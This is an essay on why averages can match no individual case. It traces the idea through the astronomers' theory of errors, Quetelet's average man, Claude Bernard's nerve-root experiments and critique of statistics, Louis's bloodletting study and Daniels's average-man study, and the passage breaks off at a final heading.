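# Why an average can match no individual case, and when aggregate figures hide the regularities that matter

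## Averaging measurements of one thing and averaging different things

An average, or mean, is the sum of a set of values divided by their number. People use averages to reduce many cases to one figure, such as a life expectancy or the mean effect of a drug. A case is one individual, trial or question whose outcome goes into the figure. The figure can be correct and still match none of the cases. The French physiologist Claude Bernard argued in 1865 that science should therefore look past averages to the conditions that decide each outcome. How far his objection holds depends on what is being averaged. Astronomers averaged their measurements long before anyone averaged people, and their reason for doing so does not automatically apply to people.

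Five patients stay in hospital for 2, 3, 3, 4 and 13 days after the same operation. The stays total 25 days, so the mean is 5 days, although no patient stayed 5 days. The median, which is the middle value when the stays are put in order, is 3 days. The one long stay raises the mean but not the median. If it had lasted 53 days, the mean would be 13 days and the median still 3.

The distribution is how often each value occurs: one stay of 2 days, two of 3, one of 4 and one of 13. You can calculate the mean and the median from the distribution, but you can't recover the distribution from them. Five patients who each stay 5 days have the same mean as the first five but a different spread, which statisticians usually measure by the standard deviation, σ. This is the square root of the average squared distance from the mean. For the first five patients the distances are 3, 2, 2, 1 and 8 days, so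 σ is about 4 days. For the second five it is zero. A manager counting beds needs only the total of 25 days, which the mean supplies equally well for both groups. A patient deciding how long to take off work needs the distribution, and preferably also the reason one person stayed 13 days.

### Many measurements of one star

An astronomer who measures the position of a star ten times gets ten slightly different numbers. The star has one position, so the differences must come from the measuring. Armatte (2010) writes this as y = V + e in *Statut de la Dispersion*, a history of how statisticians have understood spread. Each observation y is the true value V plus an error e, and only the error changes from one observation to the next. The mean of n observations is then V plus the mean of the errors. If errors in either direction are equally likely, they mostly cancel.

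The typical error of the mean shrinks with the square root of the number of observations. Suppose the errors are independent, each with mean zero and standard deviation σ. The square of their sum consists of the squares of the n errors, each of which averages σ², plus products of one error with another. These products average out to zero because two independent errors agree in sign about as often as they disagree. The typical size of the sum is therefore σ√n, and dividing by n gives σ/√n for the mean. Averaging four observations halves the typical error of a single observation, and averaging a hundred cuts it to a tenth.

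The mathematician Joseph Fourier calculated the height of the Great Pyramid by adding up the heights of its 203 steps. If every step's error went in the same direction, the total would be off by 203 times the error on one step. By the square-root rule for sums, he could expect it to be off by about 14 times that error. A separate measurement with a sextant agreed with his result. Such a check makes sense because the pyramid has a height that a second method can also measure.

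In 1755 Thomas Simpson worked through an example in which a single observation had a 0.667 chance of falling within two units of the truth, and the mean of six had a 0.967 chance. That same year, Thomas Bayes found it incredible that a poor instrument could yield almost perfect results merely because someone used it often. Bayes was partly right, because averaging reduces only errors that have no shared bias. A telescope with a bent mounting puts the same error into every observation, and averaging a thousand observations leaves that error unchanged.

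In his 1850 essay *On the Theory of Probabilities*, the astronomer John Herschel illustrated what averaging can do when that condition holds. Someone fires a rifle many times at a wafer stuck to a wall, and then removes the wafer. From the shot-marks alone, you can work out roughly where the wafer was and how good the marksman is. Even poor shooting will do, provided there are enough shots and they have no bias. The wafer's position corresponds to the true value of the quantity being measured. Sheynin (2007), in *The True Value of a Measured Constant and the Theory of Errors*, still counts the true value among the main notions of the theory of errors, and disputes modern claims that science has left it behind.

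Fourier went further in 1826, writing that a large number of observations makes up, in a way, for knowledge of the causes. This works well for an astronomer, who doesn't need to know why a hand slipped on a particular night, but much less well for someone who wants to find out what causes the scatter.

### Quetelet's average man

When we measure the heights of ten thousand men once each, the arithmetic is the same as for repeated measurements of one thing, but each record now has three parts: the group mean, the man's real difference from that mean, and the measurement error. Better instruments shrink the error but not the real differences, which are usually called heterogeneity. The square-root rule still applies, but here measuring more men makes the population mean more certain, not any one man's height. There need not be one true height that all the men's heights approximate.

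The Belgian Adolphe Quetelet (1796–1874) was an astronomer before he became a statistician. In 1823 he went to Paris to prepare for building an observatory in Brussels, and there he met Fourier and Pierre-Simon Laplace, two of the mathematicians behind the theory of errors. Jahoda (2015), in *Quetelet and the emergence of the behavioral sciences*, traces the core of his later theories to these meetings. In 1835 Quetelet published a book, released in English in 1842 as *A Treatise on Man and the Development of His Faculties*, that applied the astronomers' method to human beings. He planned to average the height, weight and strength of a nation's people, as well as their moral and intellectual qualities, such as the propensity to crime. Together these averages would form the nation's "average man".

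Quetelet called the average man a "fictitious being" and compared him to a body's centre of gravity. The comparison is apt because a ring's centre of gravity lies in the empty space at its middle. Quetelet also knew that no observation need equal the average. He remarked that the mean summer temperature in Paris is 18 degrees, although the thermometer has almost always stood higher or lower.

But the same book describes the average man as a "type of perfection", and treats departures from him as deformity and disease, and extreme departures as monstrosity. Critics at the time derided this, as Donnelly (2016) recounts in *Adolphe Quetelet, Social Physics and the Average Men of Science*. In Jahoda's account, Quetelet first treated the average man as a fiction and only later as a real type. The *Treatise* suggests that he held both views from early on.

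One objector asked whether, if the average man is the standard of health, an average over healthy people would be a better standard than an average over everybody. Quetelet answered in his preface of 1842 that one could average only the sick and arrive at the same figure, given enough of them. He thought that illnesses scatter around health as arrows scatter around a target, and that one can locate the target from the arrows even if none has hit it. This is the astronomers' no-bias condition again, and Quetelet defended it by saying that nothing proved that human nature leans one way. Fever alone makes that hard to accept, since illness raises body temperature far more often than it lowers it. Quetelet also assumed that there is a target in the human case, as there is for archers, and that is the point in dispute.

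Quetelet was more careful about individual patients than his reputation suggests. He wrote that general laws about masses are "essentially imperfect when applied to individuals". He thought the best standard for a sick person would be a record of their own measurements in health, and that a doctor should use the average man only when there was no such record.

### The chests of the Scottish soldiers

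Quetelet made his fullest case for the average man in a volume of letters on probability, published in 1846. Armatte reproduces the twentieth letter at length, and its argument has four steps. Suppose someone measures the chest of a statue of a gladiator a thousand times. The results will cluster around the true figure in a bell-shaped curve. Half might fall within 1 millimetre of the mean, a distance that writers of the time called the probable error. If a living man replaces the statue, his breathing scatters the results more, but the curve keeps its shape. If a thousand sculptors then copy the statue and each copy is measured once, their errors widen the curve further but, if they are accidental, don't change its shape.

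Quetelet announced that someone had already done the last step, an experiment with living copies. An Edinburgh medical journal had printed the chest measurements of 5,738 Scottish soldiers. They ranged from 33 to 48 inches, with a mean of about 40 inches and a probable error of 33 millimetres, and they too formed a bell-shaped curve. He said we would have trouble telling this table from one of 5,738 clumsy measurements of a single man.

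The fit impressed Francis Galton, the English pioneer of the study of heredity, who wrote of a "marvellous accordance between fact and theory" when he reprinted the comparison in *Hereditary Genius* (1869). Herschel calculated from the theory that 740 soldiers should measure 38 inches, and the table had 749. The match was poorer at 44 inches, where the theory predicted 145 and the table had 92.

Even so, Herschel, in his review of these letters, called the claim about the two tables an overstatement. The most extreme soldiers were about 7 inches below the mean and about 8 inches above it, and even a careless measurer doesn't make errors that large. Quetelet had supposed an unpractised measurer with a probable error of one inch, or about 25 millimetres. Independent errors and real differences add by their squares, so if the total is 33 millimetres and measuring accounts for 25, the real differences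 between the soldiers still have a probable size of about 22 millimetres. With a competent measurer, nearly all of the 33 millimetres comes from real differences. Armatte stresses the jump from 1 millimetre for the statue to 33 for the soldiers, and argues that Quetelet's analogy holds only if one ignores it.

The same figures show that a precisely known mean can still be a poor guide to individuals. By the square-root rule, the mean chest measurement of the 5,738 soldiers has a probable error of less than half a millimetre. Yet half of the soldiers differed from that mean by more than 33 millimetres, and fewer than one in five fell into the 40-inch group that contains it.

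The argument rests on the bell shape, whose origin Herschel himself explained. When many small causes act independently, large deviations are rare because most of the causes would have to push the same way at once. This is as true of the many small influences on a growing body as of the small causes that disturb a measurer's hand. The shape is therefore evidence of many small causes, but it does not show whether they were disturbing a true value. Herschel did not draw this conclusion. He rejected the claim about the two tables but still held that the curve put the reality of a "typical form" beyond doubt.

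Quetelet used the shape of the distribution to check whether a mean was a true one. He wrote that if you mix a regiment of very tall cuirassiers with one of much smaller light cavalry, you can still compute an arithmetic mean, but it will not be a true one. Herschel agreed, and wanted to keep the word "mean" for groups that pass the test and use "average" for the rest, such as the heights of the houses in a town. (Modern usage treats the two words as the same.) The test catches gross mixtures but misses milder ones. For example, if two equally large regiments have mean chests of 39 and 41 inches, each with a standard deviation of 2 inches, their pooled measurements form a single hump around 40 that is very hard to tell from a bell curve. The Edinburgh soldiers also came from several regiments.

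### Edgeworth's distinction

In a passage from 1885 that Armatte quotes, the economist and statistician Francis Ysidro Edgeworth distinguished observations from statistics. Observations are "different copies of one original", as when several people measure the same man. Statistics are "different originals affording one generic portrait", as when someone measures many men. Both sets of numbers cluster around a mean. The mean of observations is real, a kind of source from which the errors spread. The mean of statistics is fictitious, because it is a description that uses one quantity to represent a whole group.

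The two cases can overlap in practice. A man's chest changes size as he breathes, so even repeated measurements of one man mix error with real variation. The distinction still affects the choice of summary. When errors are symmetrical, the mean and the median of repeated measurements both estimate the same true value, and the only issue is which gets closer. The five hospital stays have no such value, so 5 days and 3 days can both be correct, each as the answer to a different question about the stays.

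An average used to describe a group can fail in two ways. It may match no member of the group. The mathematician Antoine-Augustin Cournot objected to Quetelet that a man put together from averages might be an impossible one. An average may also hide how outcomes depend on the circumstances of each case. Suppose a drug lowers blood pressure by 10 points in half of the patients and raises it by 10 in the other half. The mean change is zero, the same as for a drug with no effect on anyone, so a doctor who saw only the mean would have no reason to ask how the two halves differ.

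## Claude Bernard's argument against averages

Claude Bernard (1813–1878) thought the main task of medical science was to find out how such patients differ. He was professor of medicine at the Collège de France in Paris and had discovered that the liver makes sugar. In a section on averages and statistics in his 1865 book *Introduction to the Study of Experimental Medicine*, he wrote that averages in physiology and medicine lead almost necessarily to error. He argued that living things are so complex, and so many conditions differ from one case to the next, that the cases are rarely comparable.

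### Pulse, urine and the average patient

Bernard said that averaging a day's readings of pulse and blood pressure would simply produce "wrong numbers". The pulse slows during a fast and quickens with digestion and movement, and the average hides these changes. "Wrong" is too strong, because the mean still gives the correct total. If a heart beats 60 times a minute for half the day and 80 times a minute for the other half, the mean of 70 gives the correct total of about 100,000 beats. But the mean can mislead a doctor who counts 70 beats a minute before that patient's breakfast. The rate looks normal compared with the mean, but it is 10 beats a minute above the patient's fasting rate.

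Bernard's chemical example was a man's urine, collected over 24 hours and mixed. Urine has a different composition during a fast than during digestion, so an analysis of the mixture describes urine that the man never produced. The mixture has its uses too, and doctors still collect a full day's urine to measure how much protein a patient loses in a day. Bernard also described a physiologist who took his sample from the urinal of a railway station. People of all nations passed through the station, and the physiologist believed that he could present an analysis of average European urine. His sample is harder to defend because it didn't even contain one person's daily total.

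Bernard thought average descriptions were worse still. A physician who collects many observations of a disease and averages the symptoms will have "a description that will never be matched in nature". Cournot had said much the same of Quetelet's average man. Bernard also rejected average descriptions of experiments, because the true relations between phenomena disappear in the average.

Bernard was just as critical of figures that researchers had scaled up from a few measurements. In 1852 Bidder and Schmidt, who worked at Dorpat (now Tartu, in Estonia), collected 5.64 grams of saliva in an hour from one gland of a 16-kilogram dog. They doubled this for the pair of glands, multiplied it by four to get a figure for a 64-kilogram man, and multiplied again by 24 to get a daily total. Bernard objected to every step. Paired glands usually alternate, so the output of one can't be used to estimate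 the output of the other. Saliva flows mostly at mealtimes, and the dog had produced this much only because the experimenters had stimulated its mouth with vinegar. Nor does the flow depend on the weight of the whole body, most of which plays no part in producing saliva. The same researchers tallied everything a cat took in and gave out over 27 days without knowing that she was pregnant, and they recorded the kittens she had on the seventeenth day as excretions.

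### The nerve roots that were sometimes sensitive

Bernard's best case against reporting a rate came from experiments on the spinal nerves of dogs. Each spinal nerve joins the spinal cord by a posterior root at the back and an anterior root at the front. Bernard's teacher, François Magendie, worked out the functions of these roots in 1822. Laporte, in *La sensibilité récurrente des racines rachidiennes antérieures* (1983), recounts how Magendie cut the posterior roots on one side of a young dog, after which the leg on that side had no feeling but still moved. In another animal he cut the anterior roots, and the leg hung limp but still had feeling. The posterior roots therefore seemed to serve sensation and the anterior roots movement. But the animals sometimes showed pain when Magendie pinched the anterior roots.

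In 1839 Magendie got this result regularly. He found that the feeling came from the posterior root of the same pair, since it vanished when he cut that root. Later he couldn't reproduce the result. Another physiologist, F. A. Longet, had watched the 1839 experiments and claimed part of the discovery for himself. In 1841 Longet found the anterior roots insensitive and withdrew his claim. He reproached Magendie for reporting one thing in 1822 and another in 1839. Longet wrote that there is only one truth, and that Magendie ought to say which of his experiments he had done properly.

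Bernard answered that both sets of results were true and that the conditions must have differed. He thought that each result had a reason that someone had to find, and that it would be ridiculous to count the positive and negative experiments and announce a law that anterior roots are sensitive, say, 25 times in 100.

This took him years, and he later went through the search with his students experiment by experiment. In April 1841 he exposed ten anterior roots in two dogs and pinched them straight away. None caused pain. He had hurried because he thought a freshly opened animal was closest to its natural state. He kept getting the same result until 1844, when he remembered how Magendie had run his demonstrations in 1839. Magendie or an assistant had opened the dog's spine in the morning and let the animal rest until the lecture.

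Rest only partly explained the results. Bernard tested two more dogs in September 1844, one after an hour and a half and the other the next day, and their anterior roots were still insensitive. In 1846 it became clear that the result depended on how exhausted the animal was. Young, lively dogs that had recently eaten felt the pinch immediately after the operation, but a dog that had fasted for three or four days did not. Another dog, worn out by an hour-long operation, felt it after two hours' rest. Bernard was opening the spine without an anaesthetic, and the dogs lost a great deal of blood. Laporte describes their condition as what we would now call post-operative shock, and credits both Magendie and Bernard with recognising its importance.

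Bernard had to rule out that he was simply damaging the roots. He used the facial nerve, which has the same kind of borrowed sensitivity and can be reached through a small cut. In one dog the facial nerve was sensitive before he opened the spine, less so after a small opening, and not at all after a wide one. By then the anterior roots had gone numb too, although the operation had not touched the face. In 1847 he drew blood from three dogs with sensitive anterior roots. Those roots lost their feeling, while the posterior roots kept theirs. He tried to reverse the effect by putting the blood back, but this killed all three dogs. With chloroform the effect was reversible. Feeling left the anterior root first and returned as the drug wore off.

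Flint reported in *Experiments on the Recurrent Sensibility of the Anterior Roots* (1861) that vigorous dogs always had sensitive anterior roots once Bernard let them rest for two or three hours. Flint repeated the experiment on two dogs in New Orleans, using ether for the operation, and got the same result. When he then cut the posterior root in one of them, the anterior root lost all feeling. According to Laporte, surgeons later confirmed that pinching an anterior root also hurts in people, and that numbing the matching posterior root stops the pain.

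### The argument in five premises

Bernard never set out his argument as a list, but it comes down to five claims:

1. The outcome of a case depends on its conditions.
2. An average over cases with different conditions erases that dependence.
3. The same conditions always give the same result.
4. If results vary without explanation, some unknown condition must differ.
5. A physician needs to know what will happen to this patient.

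Outcomes clearly depend on conditions, and Bernard could list dozens that matter in an animal experiment, including age, digestion and season. A frog in winter, for example, does not react like a frog in summer. But in practice nobody can list all the conditions. In March 1847 Bernard operated on two well-fed puppies from the same litter. One stayed vigorous through an hour and a half of tests, while the other collapsed almost at once, though it had not visibly lost more blood. Bernard could say that dogs differ in how well they withstand operations, but he could not explain why these two did.

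The claim that averaging erases the dependence is a matter of arithmetic. Let *p* be the share of experiments done on rested dogs, *a* the chance that a rested dog's anterior root is sensitive, and *b* the chance for an exhausted dog. The overall rate is then

*r* = *pa* + (1 − *p*)*b*.

If rested dogs always feel the pinch and exhausted dogs never do, *a* is 1, *b* is 0 and *r* equals *p*. A rate of 25 in 100 would mean only that a quarter of the experiments had used rested dogs. A laboratory that allowed more rest would find a higher rate, and the two laboratories could disagree indefinitely about the true figure.

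None of this requires determinism, Bernard's principle that the same conditions always give the same result. Suppose that chance decides whether a dog feels the pinch, but the probability is 90% for rested dogs and 10% for exhausted ones. If half the dogs are rested, the overall rate is 50%. It would also be 50% if rest made no difference and every dog had an even chance, so you cannot tell from the overall rate whether rest matters.

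But the arithmetic is an argument only against pooling the two groups. Separate rates for rested and exhausted dogs would show the effect of rest, and those rates are averages too. Likewise, when Bernard said that the pulse slows during a fast, he was comparing a typical fasting pulse with a typical pulse after a meal. He had good reason to object to averaging the pulse over a whole day, but that objection doesn't apply to separate averages for fasting and after meals.

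Bernard thought determinism was the one thing an experimenter should never doubt. He called it a principle rather than a theory, and no experiment could have made him give it up. He accepted that no two animals are exactly alike, so whenever two results differed, he could always say that some condition had differed too. This makes determinism more a rule for doing research than a finding, but it served him well. He once punctured a spot at the base of a rabbit's brain, and the rabbit became diabetic. The next eight or ten attempts failed. Many researchers would have dismissed the first result as a fluke, but Bernard kept trying until he found the exact place to puncture and the state the animal had to be in. He could then produce diabetes whenever he liked. He admitted that if the failures had come first, he would have given up after two or three.

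Physics has since found cases where the rule seems to fail. Two atoms of the same radioactive isotope may decay a thousand years apart, and in standard quantum mechanics no difference between them determines which decays first. (Some interpretations restore a hidden difference, but an experimenter could not use it to predict the decay.) A weaker principle survives, that the same conditions always give the same probabilities. Bernard would not have called this a law, because he thought that a scientific law must rest on certainty. But physicists can state very precisely how long half of a large sample takes to decay, and that looks like a law by any ordinary standard.

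Bernard also confused probability with indeterminism, as when he wrote that statistics exist only because the facts are indeterminate by nature. Forwell (1952), in *Claude Bernard and His Views on Medical Research*, calls him "grossly mistaken" for this. The position of every card in a shuffled pack is already settled, but a player who can't see the cards still needs probabilities, so statistics can be useful even if determinism is true. *Claude Bernard, 1813--1878* (1997) reasonably treats strict determinism as a useful guiding assumption that nobody can maintain all the time, and says we have to fall back on statistics when we can't. Bernard conceded that science would never reach absolute determinism in everything.

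If there is chance in nature, unexplained variation may not be due to an unknown condition, but it is still worth looking for one. Bernard once injected ether into the intestines of starved dogs and found their lymph vessels white, as if the dogs were digesting fat. The dogs had no food in them, so he kept looking for an explanation and discovered that the ether was dissolving the oil on the piston of his syringe. The effect disappeared when he used a glass pipette instead.

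A determined searcher will find a condition that fits the results, whether or not it matters. Suppose that chance alone decided whether a dog felt the pinch, and that five dogs out of ten did. An irrelevant condition that happened to hold for five of the ten dogs would still match the results perfectly one time in 126. Someone who tried a hundred unrelated conditions of this kind would have a better than even chance of finding at least one perfect match. It therefore matters that Bernard, after noticing that his insensitive dogs were the tired ones, went on to bleed dogs that had feeling in their anterior roots and found that the feeling disappeared.

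You can also believe that some condition must differ without knowing which one. A reviewer of the time, in *Spirit of the Foreign Periodicals*, explained the quarrel between Magendie and Longet differently. In dogs the posterior root sometimes consists of two cords, and an experimenter might mistake the deeper one for the anterior root. This explanation is as deterministic as Bernard's, but Bernard's experiments count against it. When he cut an anterior root, the outer end had feeling and the end still attached to the spinal cord did not. A strand of the posterior root would have shown the reverse.

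Bernard imagined a great surgeon who always uses the same method to operate for bladder stones and finds that two patients in five die. He said that this ratio "means literally nothing scientifically", because it gives the surgeon no certainty about the next operation. In his view, the surgeon should study the deaths, find what was present in those patients and absent in the survivors, and learn to avoid it.

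This is good advice for the surgeon, but the ratio is still useful. A patient choosing between this surgeon and one who loses one patient in five would want to know both figures, and so would whoever runs the hospital. The surgeon needs the figure too, because if he thinks he has found a cause of death and changes his method, he will have to count deaths again to see whether he was right. He could stop counting only if he had found the complete cause of every death. Bernard was comparing the statistics of his day with a finished science of surgery that did not yet exist.

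### Comparative experiments and the perfect type

Bernard wanted comparative experiments instead of averages. These test two cases that are alike in everything except the one condition under study. For example, to learn what a deep-lying organ does, you can remove it from an animal and see what changes. But reaching the organ injures other tissue, and those injuries have effects of their own. So you perform the same operation on a similar animal and leave the organ in place. Any difference between the two animals should then be due to the missing organ. You don't need to list the injuries and their effects, because both animals have them.

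Bernard distinguished this from taking a system apart piece by piece. If you remove one brick at a time from the foundation of a column, and replace each before removing the next, the column never totters, and you might conclude that no brick supports it. Paralysing one muscle at a time could mislead a physiologist in the same way, because the neighbouring muscles compensate.

The more closely two animals match, the more reliable a comparison between them is. If Bernard had given a drug to the weaker of his two littermates in 1847, he might well have blamed the drug for the collapse. He knew this, and recommended making delicate comparisons on a single animal. But a single animal can change between tests. When Flint tested his first dog again after a few hours, the anterior root had lost much of its sensitivity, probably because the earlier test had exhausted the animal. The usual remedy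 today is to repeat the comparison on many pairs, choosing at random which animal in each pair gets the treatment. Unless the result is the same in every pair, the experimenter then has to summarise the differences, and the obvious way is to average them.

Bernard advised researchers reporting complex and variable experiments to study the various circumstances and then present the "most perfect experiment as a type". A type has an advantage over an average description because it actually happened, so we know that all its details can occur together.

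The weakness is that someone has to decide which experiment is the most perfect, and Bernard's own work shows how wrong that decision can be. In 1841 he believed that testing the roots immediately came closest to the animal's natural state, so if he had picked a type that year, it would have been a dog with insensitive roots. By 1847 he was choosing young, strong, well-fed dogs, opening only one side of the spine and letting the animal recover, and his chosen examples all showed sensitive roots. We know the later choice was better from the experiments with blood loss and chloroform, and from the later work on people. The chosen dogs alone could not have shown this, because Bernard had chosen them for being in the state in which he expected to find feeling.

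Bernard did better in practice than his advice suggests. His lectures on the nerve roots include the failures, with dates and the condition of each dog, so a reader can check how he arrived at his type. Rheinberger (2023), in *Claude Bernard and life in the laboratory*, finds a similar gap between the orderly method of the 1865 book and the way Bernard worked. Bernard ran several lines of experiment at once, dropped them when he got stuck and returned to them when something new turned up. He also believed that the smallest details of procedure could be decisive, and a few hours' rest before a lecture is a detail most people would leave out of a report.

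### What he conceded, and how far he accepted statistics

Bernard allowed averages for numbers that vary very little and come from simple, clearly defined cases. This covers much of what the astronomers did when they averaged repeated measurements of one star. He expected biology to express its laws in equations one day, but he objected to people calculating before they knew the conditions. Forwell thinks this objection still applies to researchers who trust more elaborate statistics. If someone has mixed measurements from rested and exhausted dogs, calculating the standard error of the mean does not separate the two groups.

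Bernard also conceded that statistics can guide a doctor's prognosis and point an investigator towards a cause that is still unknown. "I do not therefore reject the use of statistics in medicine," he wrote. But he condemned treating them as the foundation of medical science and making no effort to get beyond them.

In a 2007 commentary for the James Lind Library, a collection on the history of testing treatments, the epidemiologist Alfredo Morabia argued that people misread Bernard when they take him for an enemy of medical statistics. In Morabia's reading, Bernard thought medicine develops in stages. Doctors begin with tact and intuition, then compare groups of patients, and finally learn the mechanism of a disease. Bernard's example was scabies, then called the itch. Doctors had collected statistics on which ointment worked best, but after they learned the cause, he wrote, they could cure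 the disease every time and no longer needed the statistics. He expected most of medicine to stay at the middle stage for a long time, and said doctors would have to resign themselves to it.

Bernard's remarks on treatments support Morabia. He wrote that doctors often boast of curing all their patients with some remedy, but that they should first be asked whether they have tried doing nothing. Otherwise they cannot know whether the remedy or nature cured the patients. The physician Philippe Pinel had proposed to observe diseases for a year without treating them and to treat them the year after. Bernard liked the idea but objected that a disease may be more severe in one year than in the next. He thought doctors should observe both groups at the same time and make them as alike as possible, which is a good description of a controlled trial. Since some pneumonia patients recover and others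 die whatever the doctor does, doctors can interpret such a trial only by counting how many patients recover in each group.

Still, Morabia makes Bernard sound friendlier to statistics than he was. Bernard also wrote that statistics had never taught anything about the nature of phenomena and never could. He praised comparative experiments in medicine without acknowledging that, with patients, their results would usually be statistical.

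Bernard's one example of a successful comparison was the treatment of pneumonia by bleeding. He wrote that doctors had thought it highly effective, but comparative experiment had shown it to be a "mere therapeutic illusion". Morabia takes this as praise for Pierre Louis, the Paris physician who had published a study of bloodletting in 1835, but that may not be right. Bernard was writing thirty years after Louis's book, yet he called the example recent, and his footnote refers to a report on medical prizes for 1862. Louis also had not called bleeding an illusion.

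Louis's study is nevertheless a good test of Bernard's objections, because it shows what careful counting could do at the time. Louis selected 77 pneumonia patients who had been in perfect health before they fell ill, as Morabia describes in the James Lind Library's *The bloodletting controversy*. Doctors had bled 41 of them within the first four days of illness and the other 36 between the fifth and ninth days. The illness was on average three days shorter in the patients bled early, but 44% of them died, against 25% of those bled late. Louis himself called this result "startling and apparently absurd". He concluded that bleeding was of limited use and should be kept for severe cases. He had no group that went without bleeding, so he could not tell whether patients did better with bleeding than without it, which Bernard would have asked first.

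The two groups had similar mean ages, 41 and 38. But Louis noticed that nearly twice as many patients over fifty were in the group bled on the first day as in the group bled later, and he thought this must have greatly affected the number of deaths. This is a small example of Bernard's objection, because the similar means had hidden a difference in a condition that mattered. Louis found the difference without a theory of pneumonia, by looking at how the ages were distributed.

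Louis also answered critics who said that no two patients are alike. He agreed that nobody can assess each case with mathematical exactness, and said this was precisely why doctors had to count. Any other method would face the same difficulty, and a doctor who relied on his impression of individual cases would have no protection against it. Louis argued that in large groups the differences between patients would largely balance out. They do so reliably only if nothing steers one kind of patient into one of the groups. His own study didn't meet that condition, because more of the older patients were among those bled first.

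## Averages that describe an impossible or missing individual

Bernard complained that nature never matches an average description, but he did not separate cases that happen to be missing from cases that could not exist. The mildest mismatch is a single value that nobody has, such as 2.1 children. Combining several averages is riskier. The combination may describe a person who could exist but is so rare that you would have to search thousands of people to find one. At worst, it describes something impossible, and a model built from it will not behave like any of the cases that were averaged.

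### A value that nobody has

Ten families with 21 children between them have a mean of 2.1 children per family. No family has 2.1 children, but multiplying the mean by ten still gives the right total, and hardly anyone will misread the mean, because everyone knows that children come in whole numbers.

Cournot thought Quetelet's average man might be impossible, but he still saw two reasons to calculate means, which he gave in *Exposition of the Theory of Chances and Probabilities* (1843). Neither requires any individual to match the mean. Some means matter in themselves. For example, the mean quantity of grain a country produces directly affects the size of its population. Others matter only as indicators. Nothing in society depends directly on the mean age of the inhabitants, but if it changes, then the age structure or how long people live has changed.

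Cournot also described a French law of 1818 on taxing property transfers. Officials took the market prices of the previous fourteen years, dropped the two highest and the two lowest, and averaged the other ten. The result counted as the price in a usual year, whether or not it matched the price in any actual year. Grain prices rise further above the mean in bad years than they fall below it in good ones, so leaving out the extremes lowered the figure, which Cournot noted favoured the taxpayer. People could reasonably argue about which summary was fair, but it would have been odd to object that no year matched it.

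A mean is more likely to mislead when it looks like a value that an individual could have. In *Individual Variability, Statistics, and the Resilience of Nervous Systems*, the neuroscientist Eve Marder (2023) imagines calculating the mean number of testicles in a class of 100 undergraduates. If half of them are men, the mean is about one. This would fool nobody, but only because we already know to divide the class by sex. A biologist who gets a similar figure for an unfamiliar kind of cell may not know that the cells fall into distinct groups.

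### A combination that almost nobody has

The best-known search for an average person used a 1950 survey of US Air Force flying personnel, which covered more than 130 body measurements. Daniels (1952), in *The "Average Man"?*, checked whether any of 4,063 men in the survey was about average on ten measurements at once. Average meant within roughly three-tenths of a standard deviation of the mean, a range that includes about the middle 25 to 30% of men. For height, the range was 173.95 to 177.95 cm.

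Daniels first selected the men of average height, then selected those among them with average chest measurements, and so on through all ten measurements. The last column of the table, which is not from Daniels, gives the number of men expected to remain at each step if the measurements were unrelated to each other, calculated from the number who were average on each one alone.

| Measurement | Average on this one alone | Average on all so far | Expected if unrelated |
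|---|---|---|---|
| Height | 1,055 | 1,055 | 1,055 |
| Chest circumference | 1,023 | 302 | 266 |
| Sleeve length | 1,253 | 143 | 82 |
| Crotch height | 1,105 | 73 | 22 |
| Trunk circumference | 1,093 | 28 | 6 |
| Hip circumference | 1,113 | 12 | 1.6 |
| Neck circumference | 1,713 | 6 | 0.7 |
| Waist circumference | 990 | 3 | 0.2 |
| Thigh circumference | 1,114 | 2 | 0.05 |
| Crotch length | 1,008 | 0 | 0.01 |

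Of the 4,063 men, 1,023 (25%) had an average chest. If chest size were unrelated to height, about 266 of the 1,055 men of average height would also have had an average chest. The actual number was 302, so the two measurements are only loosely related. Sleeve length is more closely related to height. Tall men tend to have long arms, so a man of average height is more likely than usual to have average arms. Of the 302 men with average height and chest size, 47% also had an average sleeve length, compared with 31% of all the men.

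The effect of these relationships accumulates over the steps. By the ninth step, two men remained, whereas the expected number would have been 0.05 if the measurements were unrelated. Bodies are therefore considerably more regular than they would be if the ten measurements were independent, but still no man passed all ten tests.

Daniels's argument would have been just as good if he had found one or two average men instead of none, and with slightly different luck he would have. Roughly half of the remaining men passed each of the four steps before the last. If the last two men each had an even chance of passing on crotch length, the chance that both would fail was only one in four.

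He looked more closely at one of the two who got that far. Of 100 further measurements on this man, 62 were in the middle 40% of the population, 29 were below it and 9 were above. Chance alone would put about 40 in the middle, so this man was more average than most, but he was still clearly small or large on the other 38 measurements.

The popular version of the story is about crashing planes and cockpits. *Lt Gilbert S Daniels and the Myth of Averages*, a post on the forum LessWrong, says the Air Force measured pilots to update its cockpit design, and that Daniels compared them on the ten most relevant dimensions. Daniels actually chose ten measurements that are useful for designing clothes. He said that measurements for cockpits or seats would have given much the same result, but he didn't report a result for them, and his note doesn't mention crashes. The post also says that no pilot was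 within 15% of the average on all ten dimensions. The 15% figure can't be right, at least for height, because 15% either side of the mean runs from 149 to 202 cm, which would include practically every man in the Air Force. The range Daniels used for height was 4 cm wide.

Pettys-Baker, Smith and colleagues (2022), in *A Contemporary Investigation into Anthropometric Dimensions and Applications for Design*, repeated Daniels's count on two newer sets of measurements. They widened the window to 0.35 standard deviations so that 25 to 30% of people passed each test, close to the rates Daniels got by rounding his limits to whole centimetres. Of 6,068 US military personnel, three passed all ten tests. Of 2,391 civilians from North America and Europe, one lasted until the ninth test and none passed the tenth. Including Daniels's men, three people out of about 12,500 passed all ten tests, or roughly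 one in 4,000.

All three were men. About two-thirds of the military sample was male, which pulled the combined means towards men's measurements, and no woman was left after the sixth test. Pettys-Baker and colleagues also calculated that a world of 7.9 billion people should contain 387.1 million average people, which is too high by a factor of a hundred. The rate they found, 0.049%, gives about 3.9 million, and even that doesn't allow for children, whom neither survey included.

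The average man may well be both rare and more common than any other type. Daniels called him "a very rare specimen" and denied that he was the most common. But when measurements follow bell curves, people are concentrated most densely around the mean, so any other set of ten target values, with the same narrow margins, should match even fewer men. A man who is 5 cm above average in height, 3 cm below average in the waist, and so on down the list is harder to find than the average man. The rarity comes from requiring ten measurements to fall within tight limits at once, not from averaging.

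Whether a designer should use the average depends on the product. If you can make only one size of coat, and too loose is as bad as too tight, the average dimensions are a sensible choice. They will fit few men well, but any other single set would fit fewer. The average height is a bad choice for a doorway, because about half the men would have to stoop. Daniels pointed out that a doorway 6 feet 1 inch high lets 95% of the men through upright.

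Designing for a range doesn't completely solve the problem either. Suppose a cockpit accommodates the middle 90% of men on each of ten measurements. If the measurements were unrelated, only about 35% of men would be inside the range on all ten (0.9^10 ≈ 0.35). Real measurements are related, so the true share would be higher, but calculating it requires data on how the measurements combine in the same men, which ten separate tables don't provide. Daniels offered to do this calculation for individual projects, since there were far too many combinations to publish in advance.

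### A combination that cannot exist

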